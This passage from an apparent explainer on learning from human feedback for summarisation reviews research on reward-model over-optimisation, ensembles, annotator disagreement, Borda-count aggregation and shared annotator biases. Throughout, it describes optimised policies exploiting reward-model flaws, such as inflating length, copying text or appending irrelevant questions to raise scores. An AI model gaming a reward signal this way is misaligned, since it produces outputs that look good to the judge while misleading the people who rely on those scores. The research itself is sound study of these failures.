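OpenAI's reward models had flaws of this kind. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not usually ask for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised the smaller model's score for it about two times in three.

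Measuring the decline with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the results followed two simple curves:

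$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimisation undermines it. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The researchers chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

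A drift penalty did not raise the best gold score available at a given distance. It acted much like stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well.

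Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain why weak drift penalties are risky. If the reward model overrates a summary by $e$, an optimally trained policy multiplies that summary's relative probability by an extra factor of $\exp(e/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is now the coefficient of the drift penalty. At OpenAI's value of $\beta = 0.05$, overrating a summary by 0.1 points multiplies its probability relative to a correctly scored one by about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same error multiplies it by about 2.7.

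### Can more judgements or more reward models delay the decline?

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, training reward models on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

The benefit grows slowly, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak true reward rises roughly with the square root of its logarithm. If the peak were exactly proportional to this quantity, ten times OpenAI's 65,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 10%. The paper also proves an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

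$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed distance from the starting model, $\sigma$ the spread in quality, and $p$ the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit, so the safe distance depends on how much data supports the reward model. The researchers conclude that optimising a reward closely resembles using a noisy judge to choose among normally distributed candidates, as in the worked example.

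In both studies, a single gold model supplied all the labels, so the results show the value of more judgements but not of more annotators. Adding annotators could help further by cancelling out individual biases, but an experiment with one simulated judge cannot measure that effect.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the use of several reward models more directly. They trained 25 reward models of each size on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, varying only the random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they often disagreed about summaries produced by optimisation. Two models whose seeds differed from pretraining, the earliest stage of training, picked a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. The models therefore did not share many of their errors, so these could cancel out when the models were combined.

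The researchers then averaged the scores of five models and used the average to choose summaries by best-of-N. They used a still larger reward model to evaluate the chosen summaries against those of the imitation-trained starting model.

| Judge used for the search | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

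As reinforcement learning continued, the larger reward model's scores eventually fell for many policies trained with a single reward model, but rarely for those trained with ensembles of separately pretrained models. The larger model had learned from the same comparisons as the models used in training, so it could share their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the language model PaLM 2 as the judge instead, policies trained with ensembles still did better than those trained with single models, but more of the policies got worse with further optimisation.

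Averaging did not remove the errors that all five models had in common. When an ensemble scored the summaries during training, their length doubled, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post. Annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but every reward model learned both preferences, and optimisation pushed length and copying far beyond anything the annotators had judged.

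Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as the number of independently trained reward models $n$ grows, a policy optimised against their average score approaches one optimised against their long-run average score. The remaining difference in true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many models halves it. But if the long-run average is biased, the policy converges on the biased result.

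The five reward models in each ensemble also learned from the same annotators. Averaging them can cancel out random errors from training, but it can't remove a preference that the annotators shared or restore a minority view that was outvoted when the judgements were pooled.

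## What happens when annotators want different things from a summary?

A reward model trained on pooled judgements settles disagreements between annotators by a Borda count, a voting rule that nobody on the project chose. The rule goes by average support, so it can give the top score to a summary that most annotators like less than another. This does little harm if the annotators who disagree have made mistakes, but if their tastes differ, the outcome can depend on which other summaries the researchers happened to include.

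### Why annotators disagree

Four annotators preferred the fuller wedding-dress summary and three preferred the accurate one, but all seven may have read everything correctly. An annotator who wants to know everything that worries the bride will choose the fuller summary, while one who dislikes invented doubts will choose the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair from ten close votes because it showed the trade-off clearly, so it is not a typical disagreement.

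Another pair of summaries, drawn at random, shows how an annotator could simply make a mistake. A vet's assistant writes that the flea treatment Comfortis is the only product that has worked, and asks whether it is safe. One summary lists Comfortis among the products to which fleas are becoming resistant. An annotator who chose that summary without noticing the error would probably want to reconsider once someone pointed it out, whereas pointing out the invented doubt might not change the mind of someone who values coverage.

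Votes also split when two summaries are about equally good. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a pair in OpenAI's data on which 22 annotators divided 11 to 11. Both summaries are about whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones on a road trip across the US, and one also includes a request for the best route. On a different pair, all 22 annotators rejected the same clumsy summary. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much two summaries differ in quality. If they are right, annotators may split evenly even when they are careful and have similar tastes.

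OpenAI's annotators often had a weak preference between summaries. According to *DecipherPref* (2023), which analysed the released comparisons, they marked the winner as "definitely" better in 30% of cases and only "possibly" better in 26%.

Some annotators' choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should establish whether annotators hold real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. An opinion formed on the spot carries some information, but wording the questions differently or asking them in another order could have changed it.

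Annotators may disagree because each one wavers or because they have different fixed tastes, and comparing different annotators can't show which. If annotators choose the fuller of two summaries 70% of the time, two of them drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whether each has a 70% chance of picking it or 70% of them always pick it. The two cases differ only when the same person judges the pair again, because people who waver repeat their earlier choice 58% of the time and people with fixed tastes always do. The agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues report are between different people, so they can't show which explanation is right.

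Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in two datasets where people scored chatbot answers or the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing in different words, the harm ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. The researchers also classified 44 cases in which someone had given identical content clearly different scores. They attributed 57% to annotators having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot, though these labels are the researchers' own judgements about what the annotators were thinking.

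The less consistent annotators also rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that such answers do not simply cancel out. This is a problem for scores because random answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale. In a pairwise comparison, purely random answers only pull the vote towards an even split, as flipped labels do. Neither dataset contains summaries, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete texts can be more direct than answering the survey questions they discuss.

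The best evidence that annotators' tastes in summaries really differ comes from a comparison of news summaries written by freelancers and by Instruct Davinci. Zhang and colleagues asked their six evaluators which summary in each pair they preferred overall and which contained more facts. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.32 for the factual question and 0.07 for overall preference. General carelessness cannot explain the gap, because the same people judged the same pairs. However, the researchers had screened the evaluators on the factual question, which probably raised agreement on it.

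Research on chatbot answers also suggests that taste explains more disagreement between annotators than error does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

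| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the annotators. A large difference in length is easy to see, but it may not be why the annotators disagreed. Length probably matters less in OpenAI's data, where summaries had to be short, although annotators still faced a similar choice between fuller and terser summaries.

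Pairs that annotators disagree on can still be useful for training. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 of OpenAI's comparisons. The model trained on a mixture of contested and uncontested pairs was the most accurate, and the one trained on the pairs with the least agreement was clearly the least accurate. They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. Training on high-agreement pairs gave a rank correlation of 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.51 with relevance, while training on the mixture gave 0.35 and 0.74. Discarding contested pairs could therefore produce a reward model that recognises accurate summaries but is worse at judging whether they include what matters.

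### Why a pooled reward model acts as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is an obvious example. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, which for an option $a$ in a set $A$ is

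$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

$p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$. An option's Borda count is the average share of votes it receives.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of options. It also assumes that the reward model can give each option any score, independently of the others. It does not assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which a mixture of groups with different tastes usually violates.

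The proof starts from the loss. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss, so its derivative with respect to that score is zero. Leaving out a small stabilising term that Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow, this gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the total share of votes the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the share $a$ receives. The fit must match each option's total, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

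Define $f(t) = \sum_{b \in A} \sigma(t - r(b))$, the total an option with score $t$ would receive against the whole set, including itself. This function is the same for every option and rises with $t$. By the equation above, $f(r(a))$ equals $|A|$ times the Borda count of $a$, so an option has a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The equality of predicted and actual totals was known before reward models existed. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace it to the mathematician Zermelo, although early versions assumed that choices followed the Bradley–Terry model.

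Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile. Each annotator in effect marks each summary by how many of the others it beats, and the reward model ranks the summaries by their average marks. Because the marks depend only on rankings, an annotator who detests a summary lowers its mark no more than one who ranks it in the same place but finds it only slightly worse than the others.

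### A short, a medium and a long summary

Suppose a post has a short, a medium and a long summary. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them short, medium, long, and the other 40 per cent rank them medium, long, short. The table shows each summary's share of the votes against each rival and its Borda score, which is the average of those two shares.

| Summary | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Borda score |
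|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The medium summary gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the short one to each of the other two. The best-fitting scores put the medium summary 0.31 points above the short one and the long summary 1.24 points below the short one. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer the medium summary to the short one, but only 40% do. More data would not correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three votes.

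If the researchers remove the long summary, the short one beats the medium one by 60% to 40% and gets the higher score, even though no annotator has changed their mind or had the long summary as their first choice.

The ranking also depends on how often the long summary appears. The medium summary gets 40 percentage points more of the vote than the short one does against a long rival, but 10 points less against any other rival. It therefore ranks first only if long summaries make up more than a fifth of the pool from which rivals are drawn.

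OpenAI's comparisons were far from uniformly sampled. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare and chose what seemed best at the time. According to their breakdown of the training data, about 44% of comparisons included the reference summary, written by a Reddit user. A summary's score therefore depended heavily on how similar summaries fared against these references. Because each post had few comparisons, the reward model also had to generalise from preferences on other posts. This means the theorem describes only the general tendency of the fit.

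Near-copies create a similar problem. A language model often produces many versions of the same answer, and each counts as another rival. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding a near-copy of an existing response can substantially change the scores of the others. For instance, if most of a model's summaries of a post are long, that alone can favour the medium-length one.

In practice, a reward model also can't set each summary's score independently, because it scores all summaries with the same parameters. If scores could be set independently, a summary that everyone prefers to another would always score higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this guarantee can fail when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. The fitted model may rank a unanimous pair in the wrong order because doing so improves its fit to other comparisons that depend on the same weights. The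 proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

### What other rules would choose

Under a simple majority vote, the short summary comes first because it beats each of the other two by 60% to 40%. It also comes first if the researchers have a large panel vote on every pair and train the reward model only on the winners. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Training only on the winners can therefore change which summary comes first.

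An annotator chosen at random would pick the short summary 60% of the time and the medium one 40%. Whoever picks is fully satisfied with the choice, but 40% of annotators rank the short summary last.

Average utility, or annotators' mean satisfaction, could favour either the short or the medium summary. Suppose the 60% majority rates the short, medium and long summaries 10, 9 and 0 out of 10, and the minority rates them 0, 10 and 9. The medium summary then averages 9.4 and the short one 6. If the majority's ratings are instead 10, 2 and 0 and the minority's are 8, 10 and 9, the short summary averages 9.2 and the medium one 5.2. Each group ranks the summaries in the same order in both cases, so every pairwise vote is the same.

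Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. But if annotators differ only through independent random noise that affects every summary in the same way, the Borda order matches the order of average utility. Pooling is therefore well suited to careless mistakes that fall evenly across summaries, but it isn't guaranteed to recover the average order when one group of readers wants detail and another doesn't.

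Somewhat random choices can even be more informative than consistent ones. If people pick their favourite more reliably when they care more, how often they pick it gives some indication of how strongly they feel, whereas perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of their preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for annotators who each follow a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the ratio of the best option's average utility to the Borda winner's grows at least in proportion to how sharply choices respond to differences in utility.

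### Fair compromise or blandness?

Halpern and colleagues give two interpretations of the Borda count's tendency to favour widely tolerated options. The positive one is that the count selects a compromise. The medium summary is everyone's first or second choice, while the short one is the last choice of two annotators in five. If a single summary has to serve all readers, there is a good case for the medium one.

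The less favourable reading is that Borda scoring rewards blandness. Suppose annotators form two equal groups and judge four summaries: one terse, one chatty, one bland and one incomplete because it omits the writer's question. The first group ranks them terse, bland, incomplete, chatty, and the second ranks them chatty, bland, incomplete, terse. The bland summary has a Borda score of 0.67, ahead of 0.5 for the terse and chatty ones, although neither group ranks it first. If both groups like it almost as much as their favourite, it is an excellent compromise. If they find it barely better than the incomplete one, everyone gets a poor summary. The rankings don't show which of these is true, so they can't settle on their own which reading is right.

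A small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how heavily the rule can penalise divisive options. They numbered options from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number for every simulated judge, while each of the rest had a utility of twice its number for half the judges and zero for the other half. Average utility therefore rises steadily across the whole range, but the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops from about 0.89 for an option just below 0.8 to about 0.5 for one at 0.9.

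Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on real chatbot comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The pooled model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements. It was also slightly less accurate about helpfulness than the helpfulness-only model, at 68% compared with 73%. The pooled model fell between the two standards, which is hard to defend as a compromise if the harmful answers are dangerous.

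Nearly half of the summaries from OpenAI's larger policy got the top mark for overall quality, so OpenAI's summaries seem to have been more than tolerable. Such ratings give information about absolute quality that comparisons lack. They do not rule out that some readers would have been much happier with a different kind of summary.

Training the policy pushes any compromise between annotators further towards the majority's preference. After the four-to-three vote on the wedding-dress summaries, a policy perfectly optimised with OpenAI's drift penalty would increase the probability of the preferred summary relative to the other more than 300-fold (exp(0.29/0.05)). Actual training stops short of this optimum but shifts probability in the same direction. A standard that only a narrow majority of annotators prefer can therefore shape nearly every summary that readers see.

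### Can annotators gain by misreporting?

Under a Borda count, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences. In the example, the majority wants the short summary but gets the medium one. If its members claim to prefer the long summary to the medium one, the medium summary's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the short summary wins with an unchanged score of 0.6. Just over a third of the majority would have to do this for the short summary to win.

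*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that annotators can also manipulate two newer methods designed for diverse preferences. One aims to maximise the average outcome, and the other the outcome for the worst-off annotator. For the first method, the paper constructs a case in which a single strategic annotator makes the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody really cares about. The exaggeration gives that annotator great influence over the features that do matter. This is a worst case and doesn't estimate what a typical dishonest annotator could achieve.

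Changing the voting rule cannot fully prevent annotators from gaining by misreporting their preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that always picks a single winner, and under which at least three options can win, is open to this kind of manipulation unless one voter always determines the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems for learned voting rules.

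OpenAI's annotators had little reason to manipulate the reward model through strategic voting. Each made little more than 1% of the comparisons on average, and they had no obvious stake in how Reddit posts were summarised. They had a stronger reason to guess which summary the researchers would choose, because their jobs depended partly on agreeing with the researchers. Some may have chosen summaries against their own taste, as the researchers intended. Strategic voting is a more serious concern when the judges are users or interest groups who will be affected by the result.

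### How reward models treat split votes in practice

In theory, a reward model trained on every annotator's vote should give two options similar scores when annotators are evenly divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this on chatbot answers in *Diverging Preferences*. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models with 8 billion parameters on either the majority choice for each pair or every annotator's vote, then tested each model on 500 new pairs from the same dataset.

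Models trained on majority choices and models trained on every vote both favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. The researchers tested whether a small difference between the two answers' scores could identify a contested pair, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, the result was 0.458 for the models trained on majority choices and 0.438 for those trained on every vote. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.482 and 0.489. Two much larger published reward models also did no better than chance.

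Keeping every vote therefore did not make the models detect disagreement, even though the loss rewards them for doing so. This may be because answers that strongly divide people tend to differ in obvious ways, such as length. A reward model that has learned that longer answers usually win will give such answers very different scores, even where annotators are split. Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a range of scores instead of a single one, but their results of 0.615 on MultiPref and up to 0.648 on HelpSteer2 are still far from reliable.

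AI judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a language model judge named a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. On HelpSteer2, the figures were lower, at 57.3% and 64.6%. Many recent results on the Reddit test come from AI judges. If they behave the same way with summaries, a win rate of 60% could include many pairs on which readers would be evenly divided.

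Nobody seems to have run the same test on OpenAI's reward models. The results might differ for summaries, because Reddit summaries vary less in length and format than chatbot answers and OpenAI trained its annotators to share a standard. Both factors should reduce differences of taste, but neither would help a reward model detect those that remain.

### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice always produces a winner, even if the annotator would have been happy with either option. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead let annotators accept as many answers as they liked. They recruited 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers to prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers written by language models, and three participants judged each prompt.

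At least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer for 85 of the 107 prompts (79.4%). When all three had to accept an answer, the share fell to 21.5%. When only the most accepted answer to each prompt counted, with ties broken by a fixed rule, the answer in the third position won for 14 prompts, although a majority had accepted it for 73. Chua and colleagues conclude that picking a single winner hides a lot of support for the alternatives.

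Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, which makes the headline figure less striking. If each judgement had been an independent random draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, and about 18% would have had two or more with unanimous support. The actual results are very close to this. The counts show that people found most of the answers acceptable, but they do not on their own show that particular alternatives appealed to particular groups. The written reasons are better evidence of that. For example, some participants accepted an answer about the use of Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and workplace habits, while the winning answer gave practical advice.

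The study concerned contested social questions, so its 79.4% is weak evidence about Reddit summaries, but its method would still be useful there. If the three annotators who preferred the accurate wedding-dress summary also found the fuller one acceptable, outvoting them did little harm. If they thought the invented doubt made it unusable, the four-to-three vote favoured a summary that nearly half of the annotators would reject. OpenAI's nine-point scale let annotators report how confident they were that one summary was better, but not whether either was good enough.

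## Which biases remain after many judgements are combined?

Combining judgements cancels out mistakes that vary between annotators, but it keeps any bias that most of them share. In OpenAI's 2019 project, most annotators favoured copied sentences, so summaries that copied won up to 96% of majority votes against human-written ones. Closer supervision of annotators largely removed that problem in 2020, but a preference for longer summaries remained. Research with other annotators suggests that most of a panel can also miss factual errors when the text sounds confident.

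### A model that learned to copy

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that beat the reference summary on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, by a majority vote of three annotators. They found these figures worrying. OpenAI's larger 2020 policy had almost nine times as many parameters but won only about 70% of its comparisons with Reddit references.

The model mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It was somewhat selective about what it copied. Its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". However, the starting model already avoided such openings, so it may have learned little from the human choices except to copy.

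Using the first three sentences of the text as the summary, which needs no training, did just as well as the trained model. These sentences beat the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Annotators preferred them to the trained model's summaries on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

Copying has an advantage, because a sentence lifted from the text usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset, and 26 on Reddit and 29 on news made only statements that the text supported. They also trained a version that began by imitating reference summaries and then learned from human choices. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. Annotators preferred the copying model to this version on 80% of posts and 74% of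 articles, and given these error rates they were probably right to.

The annotators' preference for copied text over human-written summaries is harder to defend. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that annotators took a shortcut. The instructions told them to penalise invented information but did not mention copying, and they could work quickly by mainly checking whether sentences came straight from the text. On news, the shortcut may have led to the right answer, since the better-supervised annotators of 2020 also rated the opening sentences above the reference summaries. On Reddit, however, those later annotators rated simple extracts poorly.

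Length probably also contributed to the Reddit result. The model summaries that annotators saw had 55 to 75 tokens, whereas Reddit users could write as little as they liked. Stiennon and colleagues later found that Reddit summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor.

### Why more votes would not have helped

The 96% and 84% figures already came from panels, and larger panels would probably have raised them. If all news articles are alike and annotators judge independently, Condorcet's formula shows that a majority of three picks the model's summary 84% of the time when each annotator picks it about 75% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the model would have won about 96% of the time with 11 annotators per article. Voting strengthens a shared preference in this way whether the preference is sound or comes from a shortcut.

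The agreement rates suggest that carelessness was not the only problem. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. The paper's main text lists their agreement with annotators as 46%. The appendix lists it as 38%, with 46% for agreement among annotators, so the main text probably uses the wrong row.

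The appendix figures allow a simple test. Suppose one of the four summaries is best, a researcher recognises it with probability $s$, an annotator recognises it with probability $t$, and anyone who doesn't recognise it guesses. A researcher and an annotator then agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\,s\,t$$

Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, which makes $s$ about 0.69, and two annotators agreed 46% of the time, which makes $t$ about 0.53. A researcher and an annotator should therefore have agreed about 52% of the time. They agreed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points, and random guessing can't easily explain a gap that large. The annotators seem to have tended to prefer different summaries from the researchers, and a bigger panel would only have identified the annotators' favourite more reliably.

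The quality checks were poorly suited to catching this. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, tested freelancers on questions that several trusted annotators had answered the same way, and dropped those who did badly. This test screens out careless freelancers, but not habits they share with the trusted annotators. Scale AI only sometimes compared the freelancers' work with the researchers' own answers.

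Ziegler and colleagues doubted that averaging more labels would solve all the practical difficulties of a task as ambiguous as summarisation. They suggested asking annotators to describe or correct a summary's faults. Two annotators who disagree about which fault is worst may still each accept that the other has found a real one, which makes careless work easier to spot.

### What closer supervision changed

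In 2020, OpenAI's researchers trained annotators and held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements. To check whether the annotators' standards were drifting, the researchers included some pairs of imitation-model and reference summaries in most batches and tracked how often annotators preferred one kind over the other. That rate stayed roughly constant.

Annotators now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The larger policy also no longer copied more than the imitation-trained model it started from. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear in the post in the same order, which was 46.0% for the larger policy and 48.9% for its starting model. The smaller policy still copied slightly more than its own starting model, at 53.3% compared with 49.0%.

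The judgements still showed a mild preference for copying. Given two summaries from the smaller imitation model, annotators chose the one that copied more 58% of the time. The researchers did so 62% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so comparing annotators with researchers could not have shown this preference to be a bias. The preference may not be a bias, because copied text is more often accurate. But optimisation can turn a small preference into a large one, as it did with copying in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

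### The preference for longer summaries

Length is the best-measured bias in OpenAI's reward models. Stiennon and colleagues showed this bias in the larger model using small edits that annotators had made to improve summaries. They compared the model's response to edits that lengthened the text with its response to edits that shortened it.

| Effect of the edit | Reward model prefers it | People prefer it |
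|---|---|---|
| Makes the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Makes the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |

In the paper's appendix, the reward model accepted edits that added words about as often as people did, but it accepted noticeably fewer of the edits that removed words. The main text reports that the model accepted 62.6% of the shortening edits and people accepted 76.4%. Across the two sources, the gap is between 10 and 14 points. It barely shows in the overall averages, which are nearly equal, because only about a quarter of the edits shortened a summary.

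People also accepted shortening edits 12 points less often than lengthening ones. They may like length for its own sake, or cutting a few words may improve a summary less than adding a missing fact. The difference for the reward model was 23 points.

The same paper reports how often different judges chose the longer of two summaries written by the same model. The figures after ± are standard errors.

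| Source of both summaries | One annotator | Panel | Reward model, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, 1.3B | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 60.6% ± 4.0 | 54.3% ± 2.3 |
| Imitation model, 6.7B | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 55.0% ± 5.1 | 60.3% ± 1.1 |
| Feedback policy, 6.7B | 55.8% ± 2.2 | 80.0% ± 8.9 | 59.8% ± 2.2 |

On pairs of summaries from the larger imitation model, the reward model chose the longer summary more often than a single annotator did. It was about as accurate as an annotator on these pairs, so more of its mistakes probably came from choosing the longer summary.

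The panel's figures are less clear, and its 80% seems to rest on only about 20 pairs. An average of the three rows, weighted by precision, puts the panel about 5 points above a single annotator, with a standard error of 3. A shared preference for length would produce this kind of increase, because voting removes the random errors that partly hide the preference. It would also occur if the longer summaries were better. The table can't separate the two explanations, but the edits can, at least roughly, because a person made each edit to improve the summary.

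Hagendorff and Fabi propose either adding condensation to the criteria annotators use to rate a summary, or asking them how good the summary is for its number of words. OpenAI's instructions already listed concision as the fifth of six qualities, but the preference for length remained. The second proposal looks more promising because it makes annotators consider length in every judgement.

### What the pooled judgements reward and punish

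*DecipherPref* applied the Bradley–Terry model to features of summaries to find out which features OpenAI's annotators had in effect rewarded. The researchers sampled 5,000 of the released comparisons and had GPT-4 label each summary. GPT-4 split the summary into single facts, checked each fact against the post, and judged whether the summary was clear, was fluent, and matched the post's style and purpose. Other labels recorded the summary's length and how much of the post it covered.

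The analysis then treats features as if they were players in a league. When one summary wins, each of its features counts as beating each feature of the losing summary, and features that both summaries have cancel out. The fit gives every feature a strength $p$, and the estimated chance that feature $i$ beats feature $j$ is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

| Feature of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
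| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.074 |
| Unambiguous | 0.059 |
| Same style as the post | 0.050 |
| Fluent | 0.043 |
| No invented facts | 0.038 |
| Longest quarter, in characters | 0.034 |
| Two invented facts | 0.014 |
| Shortest quarter, in characters | 0.014 |
| More than two off-topic facts | 0.010 |
| More than two invented facts | 0.007 |

Annotators penalised summaries with many invented facts more than anything else, but they penalised a single invented fact much less. That feature is among neither the ten strongest nor the ten weakest, so its strength lies between 0.017 and 0.032. By the formula, a summary with no invented facts would beat a summary with one between 54% and 69% of the time. A summary in the longest quarter beats one in the shortest quarter 71% of the time, almost as often as a summary with no invented facts beats one with two (73%).

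OpenAI's instructions put accuracy third and style last, but in the fitted strengths, matching the post's style comes third and having no invented facts comes seventh. Annotators may have judged what they could see at a glance and checked facts less carefully.

The strengths show which features winning summaries tend to have, but not which features made them win. Short summaries tend to leave out important content, so some of the penalty for shortness is a penalty for poor coverage. A summary that misses the post's purpose may be bad in other ways too. GPT-4's labels also add errors. In a manual check, its labels for invented facts were right 89% of the time, and random mislabelling would make accuracy look less important to annotators than it was.

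Preferences also varied with the kind of text. Annotators favoured the longest summaries more clearly for news articles than for Reddit posts, and off-topic facts in the news summaries hardly affected their judgements. A reward model trained on one kind of text therefore learns a balance between length and focus that may not suit another.

### When a confident tone hides errors

A majority vote is a poor way to find errors that most people miss. If each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing an invented fact, a majority of three annotators will notice it 22% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 8%.

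Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone makes errors harder to notice. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers combined their answers by taking the most common one. The researchers also carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found an error. An output is inconsistent if it misrepresents the request, which for a summary includes the article.

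| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident outputs, where the researchers found the most. They reported factual errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate when the tone was confident, and at more than half the researchers' rate when it was cautious.

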